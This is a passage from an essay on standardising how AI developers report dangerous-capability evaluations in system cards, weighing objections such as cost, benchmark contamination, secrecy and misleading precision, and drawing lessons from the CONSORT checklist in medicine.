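The rerun is the most valuable entry because it replaces an apparent two-point rise with a one-point fall. If Anthropic used all 322 questions in OpenAI's version of VCT and the results are independent, the standard error of the one-point difference is about 3.9 points, so a trend analyst should record no detectable change.

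Every Eval Ever already has fields for much of this record. It also has a free-form section for extra details, where Drupal's developers put information specific to their project. Anthropic could put the safeguards and the verdict rule there, but if OpenAI used different field names for the same information, software couldn't match the two. Those fields would therefore need common names too.

### Objections to a common record

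The most practical objection is cost, because companies now release models so often. Most of the eight items take little work, but rerunning old models costs money, and Dhar and colleagues warn against reporting rules that impose undue computing costs on developers.

These costs are small for a large company, though. Batzner and colleagues estimate that repeating all the runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, or a few dollars per result. That estimate excludes agents and reasoning models, which cost far more. But Fable 5.2 averaged $26.54 per task on Artificial Analysis's index, and even at that rate, running a 100-task test three times would cost about $8,000.

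Time is scarcer than money just before a release, but the previous model is already finished, so staff can run the new test on it as soon as the test is ready. Trials with human participants are harder to repeat, because a company can't recruit a new group of novices every month to redo a laboratory study with last month's model. The cost objection holds for those studies, and a note that the results don't form a series would have to suffice.

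Shared tests could also encourage companies to train for them, which is a good reason that the minimum set doesn't require everyone to use one public benchmark. Still, a company that keeps any test for years ends up tailoring its models to it, even if only by accident. Hidden questions reduce this problem. NIST has started a programme that tests models on data they can't have seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, but it will begin with models that handle images as well as text, not with dangerous capabilities.

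The reruns would provide some evidence too, if companies also ran each new model on the old test. Suppose a new model beats its predecessor by 15 points on the old test but by only one point on a new test of the same skill. The old test may simply be better at detecting the improvement, but the new model may well have memorised answers to it. So the objection is still a reason to be cautious about any long series of scores on a single test, and to publish more than one series.

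Tests become outdated quickly, and a standard based on them could too. As with a legally required form, most of the fields should last, but the list of settings would need updating. Every Eval Ever numbers its versions and adds fields for new kinds of model without rewriting old records. A formal international standard would be slower to change, because NIST's draft has to pass through two committees first and NIST will be "just one voice among many". The risk of becoming outdated is therefore a better reason to start with a community format than to have no shared format.

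The need for secrecy is a harder objection to answer. The Frontier Model Forum warns that even drawing attention to how AI could help create biological threats may increase the danger. Most of the minimum set is harmless to publish, but a full description of the scaffold and other settings used to test a model's weapons-related capabilities could help attackers or competitors.

Companies could write "withheld: hazard" or "withheld: commercial" in those cells. Readers would then know that the information exists, which they can't tell from a blank, and that they shouldn't treat a change in the score as a change in the model unless the company confirmed that the withheld settings were the same for both scores. But outsiders can't check whether the label is honest unless someone independent sees the details. For elicitation in weapons tests, the objection to disclosure limits what the public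 record can contain.

Finally, a neat table can make results look more precise and more comparable than they are, and even the margin of error can mislead. NIST's AI 800-3, a report on statistical methods for benchmarks, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a particular set of questions from its accuracy on similar questions in general. If a model gets the same 187 of 322 virology questions right every time, it always scores 58%, so a company could report an error of zero. But the standard error is about 2.7 points if the score is used to estimate the model's accuracy on other virology questions. The record therefore has to include which kind of error was reported.

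This matters more as readers become less specialised. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) points out that test results increasingly inform third-party credentialing, regulatory compliance and insurance underwriting. An underwriter who sees two completed rows may assume they measure the same danger. AI 800-2 recommends documenting whether a benchmark measures the thing of interest directly or is only a proxy for it, and one more column could record this.

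VCT measures how well a model answers questions about virology, so even a complete record of a rising score wouldn't show how much easier it had become to make a weapon. No additional column can fix this. Of the five objections, the minimum set addresses this one least. The objection also applies to the system cards themselves, where the scores already appear with less information to help readers interpret them.

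### Did a reporting standard help in medicine?

Medical researchers had a similar problem with clinical trials. Many published reports left out basic details, such as how researchers assigned patients to treatments. In 1996 a group of researchers and journal editors published CONSORT, a checklist of what a trial report should contain, and many journals later endorsed it. The group has revised it three times, most recently in 2025, which shows that a reporting standard can keep up with changing methods.

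Evidence suggests that the CONSORT checklist made reports of clinical trials more complete. A Cochrane review by Turner and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. One item on the checklist is allocation concealment, which means keeping the people who enrol patients from knowing which treatment the next patient will get. In journals that endorsed CONSORT, 45% of trial reports described it adequately, compared with 22% in other journals. Reports in the endorsing journals were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant.

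The comparisons were not randomised, and few of the evaluations adjusted for other differences between the journals. Journals that endorse a checklist may already have had more careful editors, so endorsement probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Even in the endorsing journals, more than half of the reports did not adequately describe allocation concealment.

A later project shows that reporting conventions can go unfollowed when nobody checks. Goldacre and colleagues (2019) examined 67 trials in five leading medical journals, all of which endorsed CONSORT, and compared the outcomes each trial reported with those its researchers had planned to report. The reports included an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without declaring them as additions. The team wrote to the journals about each of the 58 trials whose reports needed correcting, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

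Tests that appear in or vanish from a system card without explanation are like undeclared outcomes in clinical trials. Switched outcomes in trials could be detected because the researchers' plans were public and outsiders compared them with the reports. A log of added, altered and dropped tests would give system cards part of that record, although a company could still leave out a test it had never mentioned. Reuel and colleagues include a field for a link to plans registered in advance, but it is empty throughout their data.

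Medical journal editors can also refuse to publish an incomplete report, and nobody has that power over system cards. Hugging Face can display a structured record beside a model, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't depend on it to sell access to their models. Large customers have more influence. Partnership on AI lists business customers and insurers among the main readers of model and system cards, and either could ask for the eight items before signing a contract.
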